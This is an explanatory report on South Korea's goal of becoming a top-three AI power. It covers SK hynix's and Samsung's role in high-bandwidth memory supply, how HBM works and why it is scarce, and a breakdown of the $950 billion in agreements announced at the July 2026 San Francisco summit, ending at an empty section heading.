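# SK Hynix and Samsung Electronics in South Korea's plan to become a top-three AI nation

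## The top-three goal, the San Francisco summit and the two companies

South Korea's government wants the country to rank third in artificial intelligence, behind the United States and China. The leading AI companies need ever more high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. Two Korean companies, SK hynix and Samsung Electronics, control roughly 90% of the world's supply, according to Chanlett-Avery and Lee, analysts at the Asia Society. On 24 July 2026, during President Lee Jae Myung's visit to San Francisco, his office announced $950 billion of agreements between Korean and American companies. SK Group, the conglomerate that includes SK hynix, signed agreements worth $750 billion, and Samsung signed agreements worth $200 billion, as Yi reported in *$950 bil. chip partnerships reinforce Korea's place in global AI supply chain* (2026).

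Korean officials want their country both to sell parts to the leaders in AI and to become one of them. A country can do the first without the second, but the officials tend to speak as if one led to the other.

### Where the goal comes from

The "top three" wording predates Lee's presidency. On 4 April 2024 the government of his predecessor, Yoon Suk Yeol, launched a council of officials and companies to make Korea one of the top three AI powers, according to *Government launches 'AI Strategy Highest Level Council'* (2024) on the government website smartcity.go.kr. Ramage's *Timeline of the South Korean Government's AI Efforts* reports that five days later, at a meeting about semiconductors, Yoon made the pledge himself and said Korea would invest $6.94 billion in AI by 2027.

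On 25 April, Yoon's ministries approved an "AI-Semiconductor Initiative" that aimed to make South Korea first in the world ("G1") in low-power AI chips and one of the top three ("G3") in AI as a whole by 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *National Artificial Intelligence Committee Launches in June*. Korean sources still call the top-three goal "AI G3". The initiative's research tasks ranged from artificial general intelligence to memory chips that do some of the computing.

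On 26 September 2024 Yoon opened a presidential committee on AI in the Seoul hotel where the program AlphaGo had played the Go champion Lee Sedol eight years earlier. According to the Office of the President's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024), Yoon spoke there of becoming one of the "top three AI powerhouses", and SK hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, presented the private sector's investment plans. Ramage puts the companies' pledges at $48.9 billion by 2027. Asia Business Daily's *Nation's Fate Hinges on AI... Committee as a Driving Force* quotes Yoon giving the same year as the deadline for reaching the top three.

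Yoon's removal from office in April 2025 forced an early election, which Lee won on 3 June for the Democratic Party. Lee had adopted the goal and promised far more money for it. At the first event of the campaign, on 14 April, Lee visited the Korean AI chip company FuriosaAI and promised "an era of 100 trillion won" in AI investment, about $70 billion. Daum's *AI takes center stage as candidates unveil plans* reports a second pledge, of at least 50,000 graphics processing units (GPUs). GPUs are the best-known kind of AI accelerator, a processor built for training or running AI models. Platum's *South Korean Opposition Leader Pledges $75 Billion for AI Development* tied the investment to the aim of joining the top three. On 12 May the party included that aim in the ten pledges it filed with the National Election Commission, Bloomingbit reported.

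A month and a half into Lee's presidency, The Strategist's *Lee Jae-myung's AI aspirations for South Korea may be too ambitious* (2025) questioned the top-three goal, citing limited funds and a shortage of skilled people.

Lee's government nevertheless wrote the goal into its main planning document. On 8 September 2025 it launched a National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회). The vision in the committee's plan for 2026–2028, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (Korea AI Action Plan, 2026), is "AI 3대 강국 도약", a leap into the top three AI powers. Under that heading the committee named twelve fields of work, including computing infrastructure, talent, regulation, defence, the use of AI in industry and public services, and the acquisition of AI models. The committee confirmed the plan on 25 February 2026, with 99 action items and 326 recommendations, according to Digital Today's *National AI Strategy Committee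 releases 8 months of results*.

Before that, when world leaders met in Korea for the APEC summit in autumn 2025, the science ministry was already preparing to deploy up to 50,000 Nvidia GPUs, the number from Lee's campaign. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, also repeated the top-three goal. Days later, on 4 November, Lee asked parliament for 10.1 trillion won ($7 billion) for AI, triple the earlier sum, to stand alongside the United States and China, as Kurdistan24's *South Korea Unveils $7 Billion AI Push to Join U.S. and China* reported.

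The goal survived a change of president and party almost word for word, but its deadline is now less clear. Yoon had promised a top-three rank by 2027, whereas Lee's committee presents it as the vision behind a plan that runs to the end of 2028. Which country ranks third also depends on the measure used. Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which Chanlett-Avery and Lee cite, places India in the leading group as well.

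### The summit of 24 July 2026

Two days before the summit, Kim Yong-bum, the president's chief of staff for policy, said the government wanted to use it to connect Lee's three "mega-projects" with foreign technology and capital (문, 2026, *李, 美서 샘 올트먼·젠슨 황 만난다…'샌프란시스코 AI 선언' 발표*). Lee had announced the projects, a programme of domestic investment, on 29 June (Theresia, 2026, *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power*). A senior official said Lee's message at the summit would be simply that Korea will supply memory and AI chips whatever happens (문, 2026).

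The Korea Times' *Lee meets OpenAI, Nvidia CEOs* (2026) reports that Lee first met separately with four American chief executives: Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI accelerators; Sam Altman of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models; and Hock Tan of Broadcom, which designs custom AI chips with its customers. Lee asked Huang and Altman to play a greater role in Korea's investment plans, Tan to help build a Korean AI ecosystem, and Anthropic to give Korea its "special attention, investment and contributions". Amodei mentioned data centres as one area for cooperation and said that Anthropic would sign a memorandum on AI security with the science ministry.

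The summit took place that evening at the Midway, an events venue. Four Korean business leaders shared the stage with the Americans: Chey Tae-won, chair of SK Group; Lee Jae-yong, chair of Samsung Electronics; Lee Hae-jin, founder of the internet company Naver; and Chung Euisun, head of the carmaker Hyundai Motor Group. More than 230 people attended, according to the government's account by Nguyen (2026), *President Lee to make Korea 'irreplaceable' in AI supply chains*. AsiaOne's *South Korea President Lee hosts US tech summit* (2026) puts attendance at about 150, which matches the number officials gave before the trip.

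Altman said that the AI revolution would not have happened without Korea, and Huang said much the same of Nvidia's supercomputers and Korean HBM, in remarks that Nvidia published. They were customers praising a supplier during a shortage. AsiaOne reported that Chey told the audience Tan expected Broadcom's demand for memory to exceed supply, and that OpenAI had urged SK to sell chips to it directly.

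Lee had opened the event with the "San Francisco AI Declaration", which, despite its name, is a speech by one head of state. *Lee's San Francisco declaration casts Korea as hub* (Ji, 2026) describes him reading it from the podium while the executives sat on the stage. The official English text, Lee's *San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), has four parts.

- **Supply.** Korea will be "an irreplaceable pillar of the global AI supply chain". Lee offered the country as a trusted manufacturing base for AI chips, with factories spread over several regions so that production continues through a crisis, and as a site for data centres.
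- **Use.** Korea will apply AI faster than any other country and serve as a "test bed and production platform" for it in factories, cities and logistics centres. Data from these sites would improve the AI systems, and better systems would raise productivity in turn. An "AI for All" project for all 50 million citizens is to start towards the end of 2026.
- **Sharing abroad.** Korea will help other countries, including developing ones, to build AI tools suited to their own languages and industries.
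- **Sharing at home.** Lee proposed an "AI Universal Basic Society", in which AI strengthens rights such as education and healthcare, and said that Korea was still looking for a new model for distributing the gains.

Kim gave the $950 billion total at a briefing in San Francisco on the day of Lee's speech. According to Nguyen's account of the briefing, Korean and global companies had agreed to pursue joint projects that included a semiconductor partnership worth $950 billion. Lee's speech mentioned only a "major AI investment initiative" by companies with a combined valuation of over 20 quadrillion won, which measures the size of the companies rather than the value of the deals.

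### "Irreplaceable" and "top three"

The words "top three" are also missing from the Declaration. President Lee did not use them the next day in a speech to American investors, *Opening Remarks by President Lee Jae Myung* (2026), speaking instead of an "irreplaceable Korea". He told Korean residents of San Francisco that other countries should come to think "nothing can be done without Korea", according to The Korea Times' *Lee says emergence of AI era offers Korea new opportunity* (2026). Chanlett-Avery and Lee did mention the older goal in commentary on the trip, describing the Action Plan as a bid to become "one of the world's top three AI powers", but this was their summary of policy, not a quotation from the president.

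The government still held to its top-three goal on 8 September 2026, when the National AI Strategy Committee marked its first anniversary with a meeting on how to reach it. The committee's standing vice chair, Ha Jung-woo, promised at the meeting to support Korea's leap into an "indispensable" supply-chain country, according to Financial News' *Supporting South Korea's Leap as an Indispensable Global AI Power* (2026). He evidently considered this compatible with the top-three goal.

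Ranking in the top three and being irreplaceable are still different aims. A rank compares Korea with other countries, so Korea could fall behind a rival with better models or more computing power even while all its chip factories ran at full capacity. A country is irreplaceable when its buyers have no alternative. It then has income and bargaining power for as long as that remains true, but it may still import nearly all of its AI from those same buyers. The Declaration and the Action Plan differ on this point. The plan lists AI models among its twelve fields, but in San Francisco Lee did not promise a Korean model to rival those of OpenAI or Anthropic. His audience was probably part of the reason, since a president asking American companies for orders and investment has little reason to dwell on competing with them.

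Sung-han Kim, Yoon's national security adviser in 2022–23, makes the case for treating the supplier's role as a form of AI power in CSIS's *AI Moment for the U.S.-ROK Alliance*. Kim argues that a country gains little from inventing a technology until it uses it in factories, logistics and weapons. Because American manufacturing has shrunk, the United States needs partners who can build things. America would be the "brain" of the AI revolution, and Korea would provide much of its "body". If Kim is right, HBM and the factory test beds contribute more to Korea's AI power than a ranking of the best models would suggest. But the United States and China are still the only two principals in his account of the contest. Korea connects American invention with large-scale use, which makes it a valuable ally but leaves open whether it is a third power.

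### SK hynix and Samsung Electronics

*President Lee, biz leaders to meet Nvidia, OpenAI chiefs in San Francisco* (Ko, 2026) calls SK hynix and Samsung the world's two largest makers of memory chips. Their most relevant product here is DRAM, the fast working memory of computers, which loses its contents when the power is off. HBM is a stack of DRAM chips. Both companies sell HBM to Nvidia and are due to supply the newest generation, HBM4, for its Vera Rubin accelerators. They also supply memory for the AI chips that OpenAI is developing for itself.

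The two companies are structured differently. SK hynix is a separately listed company within SK Group, and its shares recently began trading on Nasdaq. Lee credited it in the Declaration with the top position in HBM. Its sister company SK Telecom runs phone networks and plans a two-gigawatt AI data centre with Nvidia processors and SK hynix memory. The July announcements refer to SK Group because the partnership with Nvidia covers both the memory and the data centres.

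Samsung Electronics, which also makes phones, televisions and household appliances, runs its chip business as a division called Device Solutions. The division makes memory and runs a foundry, which manufactures chips designed by other companies. The foundry already makes an Nvidia processor for running AI models, Ko reports, and in July it was in talks to make chips for Anthropic. Samsung can therefore offer a customer the processor, the memory and the advanced packaging that joins them into one closely connected unit. Its $200 billion partnership with Broadcom, which runs through 2030, covers all three.

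The $950 billion is based on three kinds of document, which differ in how binding they are. A memorandum of understanding (MOU) records what the parties plan, usually without obliging them to buy or sell; Samsung and Broadcom signed one. A letter of intent (LOI) is about as binding as an MOU and often comes before a contract. A long-term agreement (LTA) is a multi-year supply contract, now usually five years in the memory industry, with agreed quantities, limits on price and a deposit from the buyer.

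Sources used the labels inconsistently in July. Yi describes SK Group's whole $750 billion as long-term agreements, including more than $500 billion with Nvidia. But SK Group and Nvidia signed letters of intent, according to StorageReview's *Korea AI Summit*, and Nvidia wrote that day of "plans for" a partnership.

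## How high-bandwidth memory works and why it is scarce

The American companies at the San Francisco summit need Korean memory because AI accelerators can process data much faster than memory can supply it. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the calculating speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022 by one common measure, while their memory bandwidth, the amount of data they can read each second, rose only 17-fold. HBM is the industry's main way of narrowing that gap.

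### Why AI accelerators wait on memory

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which stay fixed after training. When a user sends a question, the accelerator processes all the question's tokens together. It can apply each weight to many tokens at once, so the speed of calculation is usually the limit. But it has to produce the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it, and it has to read the weights again for each one. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), each load of weights is used for only one token, and the arithmetic units then sit idle until the next load arrives.

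Suppose a model has 100 billion weights of two bytes each, or 200 GB in total, and needs all of them for every token. An accelerator with eight HBM4 stacks, each delivering 2 TB a second, can read 16,000 GB a second, enough to read all the weights 80 times. A single user therefore cannot receive more than about 80 tokens a second, however fast the processor is.

*Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) makes the same calculation for an older Nvidia chip, the A100, running a small model with 14 GB of weights. Memory limits the chip to about 145 tokens a second for one user, while its arithmetic units could handle on the order of 10,000.

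These are upper limits, and real systems can fall well short of them. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) timed models of 7 to 8 billion weights on four Nvidia GPUs, serving one user at a time. The cheap, slow L4 reached about 81% of its peak memory bandwidth, but the H100, with more than ten times the bandwidth, reached only 27%. Those models are far smaller than the one in the example, so the percentages do not apply directly to it, but they show that doubling the bandwidth need not double the speed.

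Operators can serve many users in the same step, called batching, so that the accelerator reads the weights once and uses them for everyone's next token. Ten users of the 200 GB model would still get at most 80 tokens a second each, but up to 800 in total. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) calculates that a batch on an H100 would have to reach roughly 295 users before calculation became the limit. The chip can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, and one user's token needs about one operation per byte.

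Long conversations reduce the gain from serving several users at once. The accelerator keeps a separate working record of each user's conversation, called the key-value (KV) cache, and must read it along with the shared weights for every new token. For Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, Singh puts the cache of a 128,000-token conversation at 42 GB. If a user of the 200 GB model had a cache of that size, each step would read 242 GB and the maximum speed would drop from 80 tokens a second to 66. Two such users would get at most 56 each, or about 113 together, compared with 160 if their conversations were short.

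A third user would not fit, because eight stacks of 36 GB, a common size, hold 288 GB, and the weights and two caches already take up 284. Operators can spread a model over several accelerators, which means buying more HBM, or choose a model that needs less cache. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 needs about a fifth as much per token as Llama-3-70B. But most recent trends increase the need for memory capacity and bandwidth. Ma and Patterson list reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate text, along with longer inputs and models with more weights.

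### How a stack is built

To make an HBM stack, a manufacturer cuts DRAM chips, or dies, from a silicon wafer, grinds them very thin and stacks them, usually eight or twelve high. Vertical connections called through-silicon vias run through each die and carry data and power between the layers. A base die at the bottom connects the layers to the processor. Samsung makes its base die in its own foundry and now wants it to do some processing as well, while SK hynix is concentrating on packaging and heat, according to *삼성·SK, '핫칩스 2026'서 차세대 HBM 병목 다른 해법 제시* (이, 2026).

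The finished stack sits very close to the processor in the same package. Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4* describes a layout in which each processor die has four stacks, two along each long edge, for a total of eight in the package. The edges have room for a limited number of stacks, so designers who want more memory need each stack to be faster or larger.

Making the stack taller is hard. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, Jaesik Lee, who heads packaging engineering at SK hynix's American subsidiary, said a stack may be no more than 775 microns thick, about three quarters of a millimetre. The processor is cut from a wafer of the same thickness. A taller stack would rise above the processor and obstruct the cold plate that cools them both. Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling* reports that the limit was 720 microns up to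 HBM3E and that the HBM4 standard raised it.

Adding a layer therefore means making the others thinner. For its 16-layer HBM4, SK hynix thins the dies to about 50 microns and halves the gaps between them compared with the 12-layer version. Dies that thin tend to warp. SK hynix joins the whole stack in one heating step and then fills the gaps with a protective compound, which is harder when the gaps are narrower. Thin dies also contain proportionally more oxide, which conducts heat poorly, while faster connections are producing more heat in the same area. In August SK hynix was mass-producing the 12-layer version, while customers were still testing the 16-layer one. Joining the dies directly copper to copper, without solder, would save height, but Lee did not expect this before HBM5.

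### Bandwidth and the generations

A stack's bandwidth is the number of its data connections multiplied by the speed of each. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 connections, and the standard, which the industry body JEDEC published in April 2025, allows up to 8 gigabits a second on each, according to the announcement on Business Wire. The maximum is therefore 16,384 gigabits, or about 2 terabytes, a second.

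Ordinary memory is slower than HBM mainly because it has fewer connections. Ma and Patterson compare an HBM4 stack with a module of DDR5, the standard memory of servers and PCs, when both run at 6.4 gigabits a second per connection. The stack has 2,048 connections and the module has 64, so the stack delivers 32 times as much data, 1,638 GB a second against 51. Matching one stack would take 32 modules, which would draw about 384 watts against the stack's 40. A circuit board could hardly carry 2,048 connections to a processor, which is why HBM goes inside the processor's package.

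HBM4 also has more bandwidth than HBM3E because it has more connections. Siemens (2026) reports that HBM3E has 1,024 connections, each typically running at 9.2 to 9.8 gigabits a second, or about 1.25 TB a second in total at the top of that range. The HBM4 standard specifies slower connections but twice as many of them.

The makers have since exceeded the standard. Samsung's HBM4 runs steadily at 11.7 gigabits a second per connection and can reach 13, according to 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*. That gives each stack a bandwidth of 3.0 TB a second, or 3.3 at the maximum. SK hynix began sending customers samples of 12-layer HBM4E in June. Evertiq's *SK hynix ships samples of 12-layer next-gen HBM4E* (2026) reports that they reach 16 gigabits a second and are more than 20% more power-efficient than the previous generation. Mujtaba (2026), in *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex*,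 gives the stack's bandwidth as 4 TB a second, which matches 2,048 connections at that speed.

| | HBM3E | HBM4, standard | HBM4, Samsung | HBM4E, SK hynix samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data connections | 1,024 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Speed of each (gigabits/s) | 9.8 | 8 | 11.7 | 16 |
| One stack (TB/s) | 1.25 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Eight stacks (TB/s) | 10 | 16 | 24 | 33 |
| Most tokens/s for one user, 200 GB model | 50 | 80 | 120 | 160 |

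A stack's capacity depends on the number of layers and how much each die holds. The HBM4 standard allows 4, 8, 12 or 16 layers and dies of 24 or 32 gigabits, according to Flaherty's *HBM4 standard doubles channel count for AI boost*. A 24-gigabit die holds 3 GB, so twelve of them make a 36 GB stack. A 32-gigabit die holds 4 GB, so twelve make 48 GB, the capacity of SK hynix's HBM4E, and sixteen make 64 GB.

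HBM4 is only now overtaking HBM3E. In the second quarter of 2026, most HBM revenue still came from HBM3E (Counterpoint Research, *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*, 2026). By the third quarter, HBM4 made up 60% of Samsung's HBM revenue, the company said on its results call (권, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*, 2026). SK hynix expected its HBM4 to overtake its HBM3E in the fourth quarter (Nam, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, 2026). Samsung plans to start mass production of HBM4E in the first half of 2027.

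### Why HBM is scarce

HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same wafers. When SK hynix had trouble getting its HBM4 through a customer's tests in the first half of 2026, it moved some of the capacity to ordinary server memory and low-power memory, according to an analysis by the market researcher TrendForce cited in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026). Manufacturers can also move capacity from ordinary DRAM to HBM, but each wafer then yields fewer usable bits.

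Part of the loss occurs because the vertical connections, and the extra circuits needed for such a wide interface, take up room on every die that could otherwise store data. HBM3E has six times as many vertical connections for power as earlier designs, according to Siemens. Samsung told investors in October that HBM4E and HBM5 need larger dies and more steps to lay down metal wiring than their predecessors, and counted both among the reasons supply will stay limited. Fewer large dies fit on a wafer, and each is more likely to contain a defect.

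Stacking adds its own losses. If a maker added each layer successfully 99% of the time, 92% of 8-layer stacks would work, but only 89% of 12-layer stacks and 85% of 16-layer ones. At 97% per layer, the figures would be 78%, 69% and 61%. These rates are illustrative, as the companies keep the real ones secret, but they show why a small improvement in each step is so valuable. Failures are also expensive because one bad joint can ruin a stack of otherwise good dies. In July, SK hynix, Samsung and their American competitor Micron were all working to raise the share of good HBM4 stacks, according to *메모리 반도체 3사, 'HBM4 수율' 경쟁 점화…하반기 수익 판가름* (권, 2026).

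The difficulty shows in the prices. Ma and Patterson found that a gigabyte of HBM cost 35% more in 2025 than in 2023. The price of DDR4, an older kind of ordinary memory, fell 46% between 2022 and 2025. Memory had become steadily cheaper for decades, but HBM was getting more expensive even before the shortage of 2026.

That shortage then spread to ordinary DRAM, partly because of HBM. TechInsights' *The Ceiling Became the Floor* (2026) found in April that HBM production was shrinking the supply of conventional memory while the large cloud companies were buying more of it. Some products cost nearly twice as much as a year before. AI also uses a lot of ordinary memory directly. Counterpoint attributes much of the demand to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with software tools and so keep a server's general-purpose processors (CPUs) busy. 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), citing Counterpoint's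 figures, reports that data centres used to install four GPUs for each CPU and now install about two. Each CPU in Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems comes with 1.5 TB of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation.

The industry has responded to this demand mostly by raising prices. In the third quarter of 2026, DRAM makers' bit shipments grew by only about 4%, but their revenue was almost five times that of a year earlier. HBM revenue nearly doubled over the same year, but its share of DRAM revenue fell because ordinary DRAM revenue grew much faster.

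TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* found HBM selling for nearly the same price as conventional DRAM. If a bit of HBM takes more wafer area and brings in hardly more money, a manufacturer earns more by making server memory. Companies that want HBM then have to outbid the buyers of ordinary memory. According to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, SK hynix said in October that it had settled its 2027 HBM prices with its main customers and that the gap in profitability between HBM and ordinary DRAM should narrow considerably.

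Buyers have few alternatives to HBM. Ma and Patterson write that Cerebras and Groq, two American chip companies, tried to keep whole models in fast memory on the processor, but models outgrew the space and both companies had to add external DRAM. Ma and Patterson see more promise in high-bandwidth flash, which stacks flash memory the way HBM stacks DRAM and could hold about ten times as much. But flash is slow to begin a read and wears out with repeated writing, so it could store a model's weights but not the constantly changing KV cache, and some HBM would still be needed. SK hynix is helping to develop high-bandwidth flash.

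Software can reduce the need for memory bandwidth. Storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the data that the accelerator has to read, which would double the ceiling in the worked example to 160 tokens a second. Singh's comparison of methods for compressing the KV cache suggests that simple methods have a limit, because the quality of the model's output falls faster once the numbers have fewer than 4 bits. Cheaper tokens may also lead people to use more of them, in which case better compression would reduce demand for HBM by less than the arithmetic implies.

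### Who makes it

Counterpoint's table of HBM revenue lists only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, although China's CXMT has become the fourth-largest maker of DRAM overall, with 9% of revenue in the third quarter. Counterpoint and TrendForce both estimate DRAM revenue for that quarter, and TrendForce's figures are taken from Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026).

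| Share of revenue | SK hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM, Q2 2026 (Counterpoint Research) | 50% | 33% | 18% |
| All DRAM, Q3 2026 (TrendForce, in Evertiq) | 28.7% | 37.8% | 20.6% |
| All DRAM, Q3 2026 (Counterpoint, in 凤凰网) | 29% | 38% | 21% |

On these figures, the two Korean companies had about 83% of the HBM market and about two thirds of the total DRAM market in the second quarter. Chanlett-Avery and Lee put their HBM share higher, at 90%. On either estimate, an American buyer's only alternative is Micron, which is too small to replace even one of them at short notice.

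SK hynix's lead has shrunk quickly. A year earlier it had 64% of HBM revenue and Samsung 15%, before Samsung recovered with HBM4. It is unclear which company led in the third quarter. The broker Bernstein estimated Samsung's HBM revenue at $8.7 billion and SK hynix's at $7.6 billion, which would put Samsung ahead for the first time in the current boom. Bernstein based its estimates on export statistics for the provinces where each company produces or packages its HBM. SK hynix's exports almost doubled in September alone, so a few weeks' difference in timing could change which company comes out ahead.

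Samsung itself claimed only that its share of HBM had reached the level of its share of DRAM, which would be about 38%. If Micron kept its 18%, SK hynix would still lead with about 44%. Counterpoint expects Samsung to take the lead in 2027. UBS forecasts that Samsung will ship 41% of all HBM bits that year and SK hynix 39%.

HBM has become a small part of each company's DRAM business, according to estimates from Bernstein and TrendForce. TrendForce puts third-quarter DRAM revenue at $72.8 billion for Samsung and $55.3 billion for SK hynix. Based on Bernstein's estimates, HBM would account for about 12% of Samsung's total and 14% of SK hynix's, though these percentages are rough because the two firms use different methods. An agreement to supply "memory" to an American AI company may therefore consist largely of ordinary DRAM, and the two Korean companies' bargaining power in 2026 rests on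 shortages of both HBM and ordinary DRAM.

### From twelve layers to eight

In autumn 2026 Nvidia, the largest buyer of HBM, appeared to want shorter stacks. In late August the trade paper Digitimes reported that Nvidia had asked Samsung and SK hynix for a larger share of 8-layer HBM4 for its Vera Rubin systems. Digitimes attributed the request to heat, the share of finished packages that work, and the tight supply of memory (Wang (2026), in *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight*). Two weeks later, another report said that Rubin Ultra, the next accelerator, would also move from twelve layers to eight, this time because of the rising cost of memory (Wang (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*). By late October both Korean companies aimed to begin volume shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia in the second quarter of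 2027 (Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia*).

Investors worried that using a third fewer layers would reduce business by a third. On its results call of 28 October, SK hynix described the change as a way to get more stacks from the same amount of memory. It did not name the customer, and 董's account of the call says only that it is rumoured to be Nvidia. SK hynix said customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply and wanted to build as many accelerators as possible from what they could get.

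For example, 96,000 good dies make 8,000 twelve-layer stacks, enough for 1,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. The same dies make 12,000 eight-layer stacks, enough for 1,500 accelerators. Each accelerator keeps its full bandwidth, because a shorter stack has the same 2,048 connections, but its capacity falls from 288 GB to 192 GB. The 200 GB model from the earlier example would no longer fit on one accelerator, and its operator would have to split it between two.

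SK hynix also said that moving from 12-layer HBM4 to 8-layer HBM4E reduces capacity per stack by less than the number of layers suggests, because the newer dies hold more. An 8-layer stack of 4 GB dies holds 32 GB, only 11% less than the 36 GB of a 12-layer HBM4 stack. The company added that supplying the same number of bits in shorter stacks takes more base dies and more packaging work. In the example above, it would take 12,000 base dies instead of 8,000. SK hynix said it had already planned its production around this and had not changed its demand forecast.

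A supplier has reason to reassure its shareholders, but the argument holds as long as memory limits the number of accelerators. If processors, packaging or electricity became the limit instead, Nvidia could not use the dies it saved to make more accelerators, and it would buy fewer dies. Digitimes's explanation in September was cost, which is also more worrying for SK hynix than a shortage. A customer that cuts back because memory is expensive learns how much it can do without, and it may not return to twelve layers when supply improves. Shorter stacks are also easier to make. If they became the norm, the skill SK hynix has spent years developing in building tall ones would matter less, and Micron or a newcomer would have less catching up to do.

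## What the $950 billion is made of

SK Group's and Samsung's five-year agreements already account for the whole $950 billion (송, 2026, *삼성·SK, 빅테크와 1375조 반도체 동맹…'AI 3대 프로젝트' 가동(종합)*). The summit's other deals must therefore be additional, unless SK Group's or Samsung's total already includes them.

### What the total includes

News reports often gave the figure a wider meaning. *Korean, global tech firms agree on $950 bil. cooperation projects* (The Korea Times, 2026), a Yonhap news agency story, applied it to a series of projects. *Samsung, SK, Hyundai expand AI partnerships with Big Tech firms* (Nam and Lee, 2026) included Hyundai in its headline. Yonhap's Korean-language round-up, *한미 빅테크 1천400조원 AI 동맹…반도체·AI공급망 구축 본격화(종합)* (한, 2026), first spread the sum across chips, data centres, robots and self-driving cars, but later described the data centres as additional to it.

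Kim Yong-bum, the president's policy chief, gave a narrower account at his briefing. According to The Korea Herald's *San Francisco visit turns Lee's three flagship megaprojects into global investment*, he applied the $950 billion figure to chips, then discussed data centres and robots separately. 서 (2026), in *靑 "SK 7500억달러·삼성 2000억달러…美 반도체 기업과 9500억달러 협력*, also describes him presenting data centres as separate from the semiconductor deals.

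| Agreement | Value | Document | Counted in the $950 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Group and Nvidia: memory and a 2-gigawatt data centre | More than $500 billion | Letters of intent | Yes |
| SK Group and other buyers, probably including Microsoft | Up to $250 billion, no breakdown | Not disclosed | Yes |
| Samsung and Broadcom: memory, foundry, packaging | About $200 billion | MOU | Yes |
| Naver, Nvidia and Brookfield: AI data centres worldwide | $10 billion | Investment agreement and a non-binding term sheet | No |
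| SK Telecom and Anthropic: a data centre in Korea | None given | MOU or letter of intent, depending on the report | No |
| Hyundai with Nvidia and Waymo: robots and self-driving cars | None given | Not disclosed | No |

Including Naver's $10 billion would have brought the total to $960 billion. Nvidia plans to invest $1 billion of that amount in Naver. Brookfield, a Canadian investment company, signed a non-binding term sheet for up to $9 billion, according to 신 (2026), in *韓, 빅테크와 9500억달러 'AI 동맹'…외신 "AI 인프라 확산 신호탄"*. Hyundai agreed with Nvidia to build a standard platform for developing robots, and presented a plan with Waymo, the American self-driving car company, to manufacture autonomous vehicles. Neither the agreement nor the plan included a dollar figure.

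The data centres had no stated price, but Kim put their size at about 5 gigawatts and 2 million GPUs. 한 adds that the GPU figure measures computing capacity in equivalents of the B200, an earlier Nvidia model, and is not an order for 2 million chips. SK Telecom's project with Nvidia accounts for up to 2 of the 5 gigawatts, and Anthropic accounts for 1. SK Telecom also agreed with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, to extend their partnership beyond an existing project in the city of Ulsan.

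### Memory supply or data centres

SK Telecom's 2 gigawatts also appear in the largest item of the chip total. Kim described SK Group's $750 billion, of which Nvidia's part is more than $500 billion, as long-term supply of advanced memory. But NVIDIA (2026), in a joint release with SK Group, described the "$500-billion-plus" partnership as running from building AI data centres to supplying memory. 임 (2026) reported in *SK그룹, 엔비디아와 5000억 달러 규모 AI 협력…글로벌 빅테크 동맹 확대* that SK Group used almost the same words in Korea.

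The two companies are better placed than the government to know what their figure covers. Most likely, the $950 billion includes at least part of the cost of SK Telecom's data centre, and Kim's description of the figure as chip supply was loose. If so, adding a value for all 5 gigawatts to the $950 billion would count 2 gigawatts twice.

The distinction matters because SK hynix's memory sales to Nvidia bring money into Korea, while SK Telecom's purchases of Nvidia systems send it out. Some of what SK Telecom buys is SK hynix memory built into those systems. If SK Telecom paid $50 billion for systems containing $4 billion of HBM from SK hynix, a total that included both the memory sale and the system purchase would rise by $54 billion, although Korea would have exported only $4 billion of goods and imported $50 billion.

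Neither company has published the split. If building and equipping the 2 gigawatts cost $100 billion, an assumed round number, memory would still make up most of the deal, at about $400 billion of the Nvidia partnership and $650 billion of SK Group's total.

That leaves up to $250 billion of SK Group's sum outside the Nvidia partnership, more than Samsung's whole agreement with Broadcom. Neither SK Group nor the government has disclosed who will pay it. *SK, 엔비디아·MS 등과 AI 동맹 확대…7500억달러 인프라 협력* (박, 2026) lists the group's other agreements at the summit but gives no value for any of them. SK hynix plans to pursue long-term supply of server memory to Microsoft, and the agreements with Anthropic and AWS concern data centres.

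Microsoft is therefore the most obvious candidate for a large part of the remainder. Anthropic may be another. Its chief executive, Amodei, said the company had signed supply deals with both Samsung and SK hynix but gave no details, according to the Reuters story in Tuoi Tre News, *Samsung Elec, SK Group seal $950 bln deals* (2026). About a quarter of the $950 billion thus has no named buyer with a stated amount and no published document to support it.

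### Orders, contracts and expectations

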